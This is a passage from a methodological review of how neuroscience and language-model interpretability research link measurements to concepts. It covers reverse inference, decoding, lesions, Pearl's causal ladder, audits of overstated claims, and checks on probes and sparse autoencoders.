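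Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. Suppose that a feature labelled "deception" is active in 90 per cent of a language model's deceptive replies and 5 per cent of its honest ones, and that one reply in a thousand is deceptive. When the feature is active, the probability that the reply is deceptive is still less than 2 per cent. Researchers can measure the real rates far more easily for a language model than for a brain, because they can run the model on as many ordinary texts as they like.

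### From decoding to representation

Researchers can also train a classifier to tell from the pattern of readings across many voxels whether someone is looking at, say, an animal or a tool. This is called decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis, and is essentially probing applied to brains. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) identified an inference behind much of this research, which they named the decoder's dictum and argued is false. The dictum is that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

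The dictum has a sensible motivation. A neuron that receives signals from an area combines them roughly as a linear probe does, so the rest of the brain should be able to use information that a linear classifier can extract. But the experimenter's classifier is not part of the brain. It exploits any difference between the two sets of patterns, and the experimenter often doesn't know which one. The brain may also not use the information at all, just as a language model may not use information found in its activations.

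For the animals and tools, the unstated assumption is that activity in this area differs because the pictures show different categories, and that other areas use that difference when the person recognises the object. Successful decoding does not establish either claim. Animals tend to have more curves than tools, for instance, so the area might respond to curves.

A decoder can succeed even when the researcher is wrong about the form of the brain's code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The two systems arrange information differently (six is 6 in decimal and 110 in binary), but each decimal number has exactly one binary equivalent, so a decoder can learn to translate. Its success therefore doesn't show that the two representations share a code.

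Researchers can test the assumption that the brain uses decoded information by checking whether that information predicts what people do. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, first located brain areas from which a classifier could decode the category of a picture. They then tested whether the same classifier could predict how people categorised pictures. A classifier places each picture at some distance from its boundary between two categories, and researchers doing this kind of study usually test whether people respond faster to pictures far from the boundary.

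Grootswagers and colleagues could decode category throughout the visual parts of the brain, but only some of the decodable patterns predicted behaviour. The relationship was strongest in the anterior ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Under the decoder's dictum, all of these areas represent category, but far fewer do if a representation must also bear on behaviour.

Even when activity in a brain area predicts a decision, the brain may not use that activity to make the decision. The area might only receive a copy of information that a different area uses. Ritchie and colleagues also held that predicting behaviour is not enough. A failed prediction isn't conclusive either, because fMRI is coarse and may miss the signals that matter.

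### What researchers mean by "representation"

Some of this disagreement is about the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways researchers use it.

- *Information.* A state represents anything on which it genuinely depends. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.
- *Usability.* The information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a form that other parts of the system could readily use. The eye's output contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain must do a lot of further processing before a linear classifier could extract the object's identity.
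- *Use.* The state must actually affect what happens later. A rat might have easily decodable information about the texture of a maze's walls and ignore it completely while looking for food.

Baker and colleagues do not rank these senses, because each suits a different kind of research. But which sense a researcher chooses affects which claims the evidence supports. For example, they point out that the information sense does not account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side for a cup, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet their visual activity still depends on the cup's position as closely as it did before.

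The meaning of "representation" may not be settled even within a single discipline. In *Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from several countries. They asked whether expressions such as "representation", "about" and "carry information" fitted what the brain was doing in experimental scenarios.

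Responses to Favela and Machery's survey differed little between disciplines. Researchers seemed unsure which kinds of brain activity involved representations, and they preferred plainly causal descriptions of the brain's response to a stimulus. Favela and Machery considered whether scientists should reform the concept or abandon it. The survey suggests that readers can't tell from the word "represents" alone which linking assumption an author is making. It doesn't show that the word is useless, because people may use a word competently in their own research and still hesitate over an artificial scenario.

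### From disruption to function

The usual way to find out whether a brain uses some activity is to interfere with it. If silencing a region stops an animal from doing something, that does not by itself show that the region's function is to produce that behaviour.

In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Timothy Otchy and colleagues tested this reasoning in zebra finches, small songbirds that learn their songs. When they temporarily silenced a brain region called Nif, the birds' songs deteriorated immediately. The songs also deteriorated after they permanently destroyed Nif, but recovered within days. If Nif produced an essential part of the song, its permanent loss should have been at least as harmful as a brief interruption.

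Otchy and colleagues explained the difference by examining HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and helps control song. Silencing Nif abruptly disturbed HVC's activity. After a permanent lesion, HVC's activity returned to normal over several days, and the song returned with it. HVC could evidently support the song without Nif, but not while it was adjusting to the sudden loss of its usual input. Otchy and colleagues also found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex in rats severely impaired a learned movement that recovers by itself after permanent damage to the same area.

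The conclusion that Nif produces song depended on the unstated assumption that silencing this region removes its own contribution and leaves every other region working normally. This is mainly an identification assumption. The recovery alone would not have shown that the assumption was false, because another region might have taken over Nif's function, so Otchy and colleagues also needed the evidence from HVC.

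*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the finch experiment as a warning to people who study language models. Attention heads move information between a model's tokens. When researchers remove one, later components may partly compensate, to a degree that varies between inputs. This compensation could lead someone to underestimate a component's importance, whereas the finch experiment could lead them to overestimate a region's. In both cases, the change in behaviour reflects the rest of the system as well as the disrupted part.

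Disruption is more informative when researchers write down the competing explanations and choose interventions that distinguish them. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, an area in each half of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity independently, both might have held spare copies, or each might have needed the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This indicated that either side could maintain the plan and help to restore it on the other. Silencing only one side would have ruled out fewer of these possibilities.

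### Whether the errors became rarer

The critique of reverse inference changed how neuroscientists talk about their results. By 2013 Poldrack was complaining that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had begun to pervade peer reviews. He said he would never use it in a review himself, because he had never called the practice wholly fallacious. Training material now warns about reverse inference. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 primer on a more portable way of measuring brain activity, explains that fearful faces activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala doesn't prove fear.

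Some authors also raise the objection to their own work. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study from 2023, defends its reverse inference and criticises the view that all such inferences are invalid. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) recommends checking an interpretation against meta-analyses, questionnaires and behaviour. Neurosynth now calls its "reverse inference maps" "association tests", a more modest description of what they measure. Brain imagers also have a reporting checklist, COBIDAS.

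In 2011 Poldrack complained that some researchers were citing his critique as a fig leaf while continuing to make the inferences it warned against. In 2017 *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* reported that most of the imaging studies it reviewed had inferred mental activities from brain data without supporting behavioural evidence. In December 2025 *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* made the same criticism of the moral-dilemma research Poldrack had discussed in 2006.

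Nobody appears to have counted reverse inferences, or the errors about decoding and disruption, in comparable samples of papers from before and after 2006, so it isn't known whether any of them became rarer. The examples show that reverse inference persisted through two decades of criticism, but not how common it is. Reverse inferences would be hard to count because they often take up only a sentence or two of a discussion section. When the author leaves the assumption out, the person counting also has to guess whether the sentence is a hypothesis or a conclusion.

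## Deciding what a claim asserts, and how often papers overstate it

An author has to decide what a paper claims about a concept before explaining how a measurement relates to that concept. Suppose researchers study a language model's refusals and find something at layer 15. They might claim that a classifier can decode refusal from that layer's activations, that changing those activations changes whether the model refuses, or that the model represents refusal there. These claims sound similar in an abstract, but they need different evidence, and people disagree about what "represents" means.

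### The causal ladder

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the February 2026 paper that described the sparse shift autoencoder, Shruti Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

On the association rung, researchers only observe. Let h be the activations at a layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The researchers ask whether knowing h changes the probability of refusal:

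p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of all prompts, but 90 per cent of those that get a high score from a probe on layer 15. The researchers can write that refusal is decodable from layer 15. Joshi and colleagues would not let them write that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons and affect both layer 15 and, by a separate route, whether the model refuses. Layer 15 would then predict refusals without helping to cause them.

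On the intervention rung, researchers replace h with a value h̃ of their choosing, let the rest of the computation run, and compare

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

where "do" means that they set the value and did not merely observe it. If the refusal rate changes, they can write that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. They can't yet call this part of the network *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts might have the same effect. Nor can they assume that the result holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

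The counterfactual rung concerns a single run of the model. Suppose a jailbreak x₀ produced activations h₀ and a harmful answer y₀. Researchers ask what change to h₀ would have made the model refuse x₀. They can't answer this from an average effect, because an intervention that raises the refusal rate from 30 to 60 per cent might still cause the model to answer some prompts that it used to refuse. A counterfactual result supports a claim about that one run. To extend the claim to other inputs, researchers need a structural model, which specifies how the variables affect one another.

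Interpretability researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors never observe a counterfactual directly because they can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Even so, Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they point out that someone has to specify which variables stay fixed.

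A finding on any of the three rungs can have the wrong name, like the invented company's "anger" direction. Joshi and colleagues discuss this problem separately from the rungs. A feature might match "honesty" on one set of contrasting examples and "formality" on another, so they recommend treating the label as belonging to the feature and the examples together.

### What "represents" adds

No rung of the ladder simply means "represents", and philosophers and neuroscientists attach different conditions to the word. The ladder's rungs are ordered, while Baker and colleagues let an author choose among three senses: information, usability and use. The information sense requires only association. Their standard example of evidence for the usability sense is linear decoding. For the use sense, they would want evidence that intervening on the state predictably affects the model's output.

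Suppose a paper claims that "the model represents refusal at layer 15" and its only evidence is an accurate linear probe. Joshi and colleagues would call that an overstatement, but it is a fair report under the usability sense of "represents." Both verdicts can be right, so the reader needs to know which sense the author meant.

Even evidence that a system uses a representation may not settle the representation's content. Baker and colleagues cite research on how frogs detect prey, in which scientists found the neural activity that supports this behaviour but still debate what exactly that activity represents and in what format. A failed decoding test rules out only the format that the decoder could read.

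The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's "Operationalizing representation in natural language processing" (2023) sets out criteria, specifically for language models, for deciding when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property such as grammatical number. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises her three conditions, which can be illustrated with a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet".

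1. Information: the activations bear information about the property. A probe can tell from them that the subject is plural.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform the task. If researchers change the activations to indicate a singular subject, the model continues with "is" instead of "are".
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong. On a confusing sentence they might indicate a singular subject when the subject is plural.

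The first two correspond roughly to association and intervention, but the ladder has no equivalent of the third. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. A state therefore can't carry false information in this sense, but people ordinarily think that a representation can be false.

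*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two features of Harding's account. The first is that her criteria apply to one task at a time, so the same activations might represent number when a model completes a sentence but not when it translates one. The paper argues that this makes claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory. The second is the misrepresentation condition. Harding wanted representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation doesn't need the condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also considers the condition redundant for identifying beliefs.

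The condition creates a practical problem for anyone who names a direction. The "anger" direction scores high on a polite request for a refund. The researchers who named it could say the model misrepresented the request as angry, while a critic could say the direction never tracked anger. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a brain area that responds to faces. Suppose it responds the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. The area has misrepresented the outlet if its function is to find people, but not if it represents "faces or face-like objects". An author who uses "represents" should therefore decide in advance which mismatches would count as errors by the model and which would be evidence that the direction is misnamed.

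| Account | What "represents" requires | Is an accurate linear probe enough? | Is a successful intervention enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, when coding papers | Counterfactual evidence | No | No |
| Baker and colleagues, information | A genuine dependence on the concept | Yes, if the dependence is genuine | Not needed |
| Baker and colleagues, usability | Relevant information in a readable format | Yes, if the concept matters to the system's goals | Not needed |
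| Baker and colleagues, use | An effect on later processing | No | Yes, though the content may remain unclear |
| Harding | Information, use in a task and possible misrepresentation | No | Only if the other conditions also hold |

### How often the wording exceeds the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026, published at machine-learning and language-processing venues or as preprints. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, so the sample isn't random. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, extracted 186 claims from the papers and gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording.

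A written codebook assigned methods and wording to rungs. Probing counted as association, while patching, ablation (removing a component) and steering counted as intervention. The codebook classified wording mostly by its verbs. "Predicts" and "is decodable from" indicated association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" indicated intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" belonged on the top rung. The gap was the wording's rung minus the method's, or zero if the wording's rung was lower. A paper that used a probe and wrote "the model encodes sentiment" had a gap of two.

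In this main coding, the wording was stronger than the method supported in 99 of the 185 scorable claims, or 53.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63). The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", and two rungs for the other 23. The rate was 53.3 per cent in abstracts and 52.9 per cent elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the overstatement. Papers on circuit discovery had an average rate of 64 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for applied work.

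The scoring rules were strict. "May encode" counted as "encodes", and an author who wrote "the circuit" in the abstract got no credit for admitting later that other circuits might exist. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47 per cent. A gap is also a poor guide to whether a finding is true. One paper was scored as having gaps for its claim that an algorithm had been fully reverse-engineered, but several groups had replicated its results. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

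They then had seven language models code the same claims with the same codebook. The share of claims coded as having a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large. With a fixed prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 per cent of claims, nearly 12 points below its figure in the earlier main coding, which had involved search tools, repeated refinement and human oversight.

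Agreement was higher on the method's rung than on the wording's. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for both the wording's rung and the gap. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 before seeing the data, and the coding of wording fell below it. All seven models assigned the same rung to the method in 69.9 per cent of claims, but to the wording in only 34.4 per cent.

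People's part in the coding was limited to defining the rungs, reviewing the worked examples and adjudicating about 25 claims. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84 per cent needed no correction, and most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. This is reassuring about the extraction, but much less so about the judgement of what "encodes" means. The models had also learned from overlapping text, including interpretability papers, so they may make the same mistakes. Joshi and colleagues call the agreement between models a consistency check, which seems right. They prefer to report that 47 to 54 per cent of claims use elevated language, but the spread between models suggests a wider range, from about a third to two thirds.

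### Where "encodes" belongs

The same paper ends with a checklist for authors, which gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an *association* claim. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" therefore has a two-rung gap under the codebook but none under the checklist. The codebook lists this pairing among its recurring patterns, so recoding the papers by the checklist's rule would yield fewer gaps. The codebook also counts interchange interventions, the swaps researchers use to test causal abstraction, as interventional evidence, while the checklist counts them as counterfactual.

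Joshi and colleagues themselves observe that authors often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". If specialists can put the same word on the top and bottom rungs in one paper, reviewers have little hope of enforcing a list of approved verbs. An author can avoid the problem by writing out the claim, such as "a linear probe on layer 15 predicts refusal on new prompts with 85 per cent accuracy". Adding "so the layer encodes refusal" would then do little harm, since readers could see what the author meant.

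Joshi and colleagues cite two papers as models of careful wording. One reports that sparse autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline" and the other that probes "fail to generalise". Both statements likewise describe how a method performed and make no claim about the model's inner workings. This is easier for evaluations and applied work than for papers whose sole purpose is to explain a mechanism.

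### How often papers state their assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu audited what papers disclose rather than how they word their claims. One coder examined ten papers on circuit discovery, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and recorded what a search of the main text found. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and included several of the field's best-known works.

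None of the ten papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not state any explicitly. The coder found no test in any paper that could falsify its claim, though three papers had a partial sensitivity analysis. Eight abstracts only implied causal claims, and the other two made them explicitly without stating the basis for them.

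The coder also looked for what Lin and Liu call validation-metric substitution, in which authors use a validation metric to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. A validation metric is a score reported in support of an interpretation, such as the size of a patching effect. Five papers did this and three did it in part. The two that kept the score and the assumptions separate were both written to expose failures of such metrics. In one, by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, patching along what looked like the right direction changed the model's behaviour as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so the patching effect alone couldn't show which direction mattered.

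In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. Again they coded no paper as having a dedicated section. They found that 19 papers substituted a metric for an assumption if disagreements were settled with the more lenient label, and 26 if they were settled with the harsher one. Under the lenient rule, all six sparse-autoencoder papers and all three causal-abstraction papers made this substitution, compared with two of seven activation-patching papers. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful.

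An abstract is a poor place to look for a missing section. Authors seldom list their section headings there, so an abstract that doesn't mention assumptions is what one would expect whether or not the paper has a section about them. Let s be the share of papers that have such a section, and m the chance that the abstract of such a paper reveals it. If papers are independent, the probability that 30 abstracts reveal none is

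(1 − sm)³⁰

Suppose that half of all papers had the section and one in fifty of those papers mentioned it in the abstract. Then s is 0.5, m is 0.02, and the probability of finding none is 74 per cent. The count of zero in thirty is therefore almost no evidence about the main texts. Lin and Liu do say that they audited the part of a paper that readers see first and did not code the full text. But they also report that 0 of 30 papers "contain" a dedicated section, which is a claim about the main text, and by their own standard they needed an assumption to infer it from the abstracts.

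The figures for substitution have the same weakness, since an author might report a score in the abstract and state the assumptions on page four. That leaves the audit of ten papers, none of which had a dedicated section. Even if the ten had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Dedicated sections are probably rare, since the ten include papers that later researchers copied, but nobody has yet measured how rare.

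### Whether reviewers would agree

The two coders often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed its assumptions at all. They gave the same answer for 57 per cent of the papers, which means that they differed on 13 of the 30. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for this item was 0.26, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 42 per cent of the papers by chance. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for falsifiability and 0.43 for substitution. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa between their disclosure labels and those agreed earlier was only 0.08, largely because this coder used "partial" much more often.

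Most of the original disagreement was about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations counted as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu think this strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't contain assumption statements that readers can easily identify. They have a point. The coders read only abstracts, which weren't written with the item in mind, so full texts with a clear heading might produce better agreement. But the rubric could also be at fault. If "partial disclosure" is vague, whether a paper passed at a conference that adopted the item would depend on who reviewed it.

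On this evidence, a conference could ask reviewers to check that a section exists, but not to judge whether its contents are adequate. Even the evidence for the existence check is weaker than it looks, because the coders agreed that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section, so they never had to recognise one. A better trial would give reviewers full papers, some with good declarations and some with poor ones, and measure how often the reviewers agreed.

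Joshi and colleagues compared verbs with methods, and Lin and Liu looked for the conditions behind causal claims. Neither audit was designed to count linking assumptions. A paper could therefore pass both by matching its verbs to its method and listing every identification assumption, even if it called a refund direction "anger".

### A claim with written criteria

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which does state how it links activations to an ambitious human concept. The paper borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can access. Anthropic introduced the findings to general readers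 on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models*.

The paper's main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. They average this over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Combining J_ℓ with the weights that convert the final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the "Soccer" direction makes the model more disposed, on average, to say "Soccer" at some point. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of activation space made up of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

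Gurnee and colleagues call a set of representations "workspace-like" if it has five functional properties, and they test for each property, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby" | The model says it thought of rugby |
| Directed modulation | Tell the model to think about citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" tops the lens's list of words |
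| Internal reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" when the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | The answer changes from 8 to 6; similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 prompts |
| Flexible generalisation | Swap one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model names a French author when asked for one, but continues the passage in Spanish |

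Most of this evidence is interventional, and some of it is strong. The researchers split their concept representations into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 5 per cent. This supports the stronger claim that the J-space has a special role in verbal report, not just that it has some effect.

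No evidence on the ladder can settle whether five such properties amount to a global workspace. That is the linking assumption, and readers can dispute it because it is written down. Verbal report supports the theory least, because the researchers built the lens from effects on output and acknowledge that some relationship was bound to appear. Selectivity predicts that deliberate tasks need the J-space and automatic ones do not, but the paper also suggests that one could define a task as automatic if it runs without the J-space, and under that definition the prediction can't fail. To keep it testable, an author would have to list the automatic tasks before running the experiment.

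The title also goes further than the definition, because "form a global workspace" may suggest the brain's architecture as well as the functions that "workspace-like" describes. Gurnee and colleagues state two limits in the text that a reader who sees only the title will miss: they do not claim the full architecture, which in the brain includes separate processors and signals that loop back, and they take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

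Anthropic published responses from invited outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, included an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The others mostly discussed how to interpret the findings.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, separated three claims that a reader might take from the paper. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning (a "privileged set"). A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, with specialised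 modules and a broadcast to all of them. They found strong support for the privileged set, but the evidence for a stream, though suggestive, did not convince them. For example, some attention heads copy J-space information especially well on average, but each might copy only a fragment of it. They also warned that the lens would tend to pick out influential directions even if they had little else in common.

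Butlin and colleagues did not object to the term "global workspace", but they pointed out that the J-space can only approximate any real workspace because it consists of directions for single tokens. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have their own direction, while "sheepdog" may have none.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, were more enthusiastic and called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. But their version of the theory requires ignition, which is not among the paper's five properties. In ignition, brain activity jumps abruptly to a sustained, widespread state when a stimulus becomes conscious, rather than rising gradually with the stimulus's strength. They proposed testing for this by showing a model an image at increasing levels of contrast to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while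 earlier layers respond gradually.

Gurnee and colleagues added analyses in response to an early draft of this commentary. When a model received ambiguous evidence, its early layers reflected the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. Holding a concept in mind also made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache took both results as signs that the workspace has limited capacity, but still thought ignition had not been fully demonstrated.

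## The assumptions each interpretability method needs

Once authors have decided what a claim asserts, they can write down what must be true for their evidence to support it. Lin and Liu's list of twelve identification assumptions for four methods is a starting point. Most concern causation, but three mainly concern meaning and one concerns both.

| Method | Assumption | What it says | Mainly about |
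|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Circuit completeness | The patched components account for every causal route | Causation |
| Activation patching | Pathway exclusivity | Patching activates no normally idle route | Causation |
| Activation patching | Metric sufficiency | The output score reflects the property of interest | Meaning |
| Sparse autoencoders | Basis recoverability | The features are the model's own, not an arbitrary rotation of them | Causation |
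| Sparse autoencoders | Atomicity | No feature breaks down into simpler ones | Both |
| Sparse autoencoders | Monosemanticity | Each feature corresponds to one coherent concept | Meaning |
| Sparse autoencoders | Feature completeness | The features include every causally relevant one | Causation |
| Causal abstraction | Alignment faithfulness | The match with the small causal model holds under intervention | Causation |
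| Causal abstraction | Optimisation validity | The search finds a genuine match, not a statistical artefact | Causation |
| Probing with ablation | Causal locality | The representation occupies a few neurons or a small subspace | Causation |
| Probing with ablation | Intervention completeness | Ablation removes everything the activations hold about the concept | Causation |
| Probing with ablation | Behavioural sufficiency | The change in behaviour reflects the concept under test | Meaning |

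Even the items about meaning don't commit an author to a particular concept. A feature that is active only on the letters "coff" is monosemantic, but "coffee" would be the wrong name for it. Authors therefore have to add their own assumption linking the feature to the concept. They should also check Lin and Liu's summaries of other people's experiments against the original papers before copying them, because some differ.

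### Probes

A researcher who reports only that a probe predicts certain labels makes no causal claim, so needs no causal assumption. The linking assumption is that the score w·h + b tracks the named concept rather than a nuisance attribute, such as the food in Klein's restaurant reviews. The usual metric is accuracy on new texts.

Accuracy can be high because the probe, rather than the network, has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They then calculated

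selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 93 per cent on random labels, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and the 97 per cent would be weak evidence of what the network represents.

A highly selective probe may still pick up information that the network never uses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by deleting the information and watching what happened to the network's predictions. If w is the direction a linear probe has learned, one can remove it from the activations with

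h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The researcher trains a new probe on h′, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network's predictions depended on the property.

This test relies on Lin and Liu's three assumptions for probing with ablation. If deleting the directions doesn't change the network's predictions, the network may not use the concept, or it may encode the concept in a form that linear probes can't detect. If the predictions do change, the deleted directions may also have encoded other information.

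In a more recent experiment, reported in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sums of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A direction in the residual stream separated the plus sums from the minus sums very well. Quirke then added this direction to the activations while the model was answering. If the direction encoded the operation, the model should have answered (7 + 2) × 3 with 15 instead of 27, because (7 − 2) × 3 is 15.

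That kind of switch happened in none of 32 trials, and in none of 32 in the opposite direction. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 11 per cent. Sums of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. The evidence is weaker for one direction of the multiplication sums, because the added activity barely disturbed the output there. Quirke also had no independent proof that a change at that layer could ever switch the operation. Still, someone who had seen only the probe's accuracy would probably have expected at least a few switches.

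### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE turns activations x into feature strengths f, then rebuilds the activations as x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the strengths from going below zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once and λ sets its weight. Each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature.

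Researchers usually report how closely x̂ matches x, along with an automated interpretability score. To compute the score, they give a language model new texts with some words marked and have it judge from a feature's label whether the marks show where the feature is active. A score of 0.5 means the judgements are no better than chance, and 1 means they are perfect.

The linking assumption is that the label correctly describes what activates the feature in all the texts the claim covers, not just the few that activate it most. The identification assumptions are that the features belong to the network rather than to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the data, that the set of features is complete, and that each feature is atomic, meaning it can't be split into simpler ones.

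#### Features from networks that have learned nothing

If a high score shows that an SAE has recovered something the network learned, an SAE trained on an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they also replaced each word's input with fresh random noise every time the word appeared.

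For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

A random network can score well because its input already has structure. Suppose that x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of a few active properties of the text, D turns them into activations, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W, even a random one, gives

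Wx = (WD)z + Wε

which has the same form, with WD in place of D. The SAE can therefore still find the properties in z. Transformers do more than multiply by one matrix, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks merely preserve this structure or also strengthen it.

Features from the random networks tended to be active on one word or a few, at every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers covered a wider range of words. A label such as "the word coffee" may therefore be accurate for a feature of a random network. In that case the linking assumption holds, but it is a mistake to infer from the score that the network learned the feature in training. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, but claim that the average score can't show it.

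In an earlier, more encouraging result, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that interpretability scores separated trained networks from random ones quite well. According to Heap and colleagues, the comparison used single-layer transformers, but Lin and Liu describe it as research on GPT-2, whose smallest version has twelve layers. The score seems to be more informative for small networks, so readers who trust Lin and Liu's description would expect the result to extend further than it does.

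#### Missing features and compound features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested completeness by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They took features from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then rebuilt the activations more accurately, the added feature must have held information that it lacked. This happened mostly with features whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE. (Two identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.)

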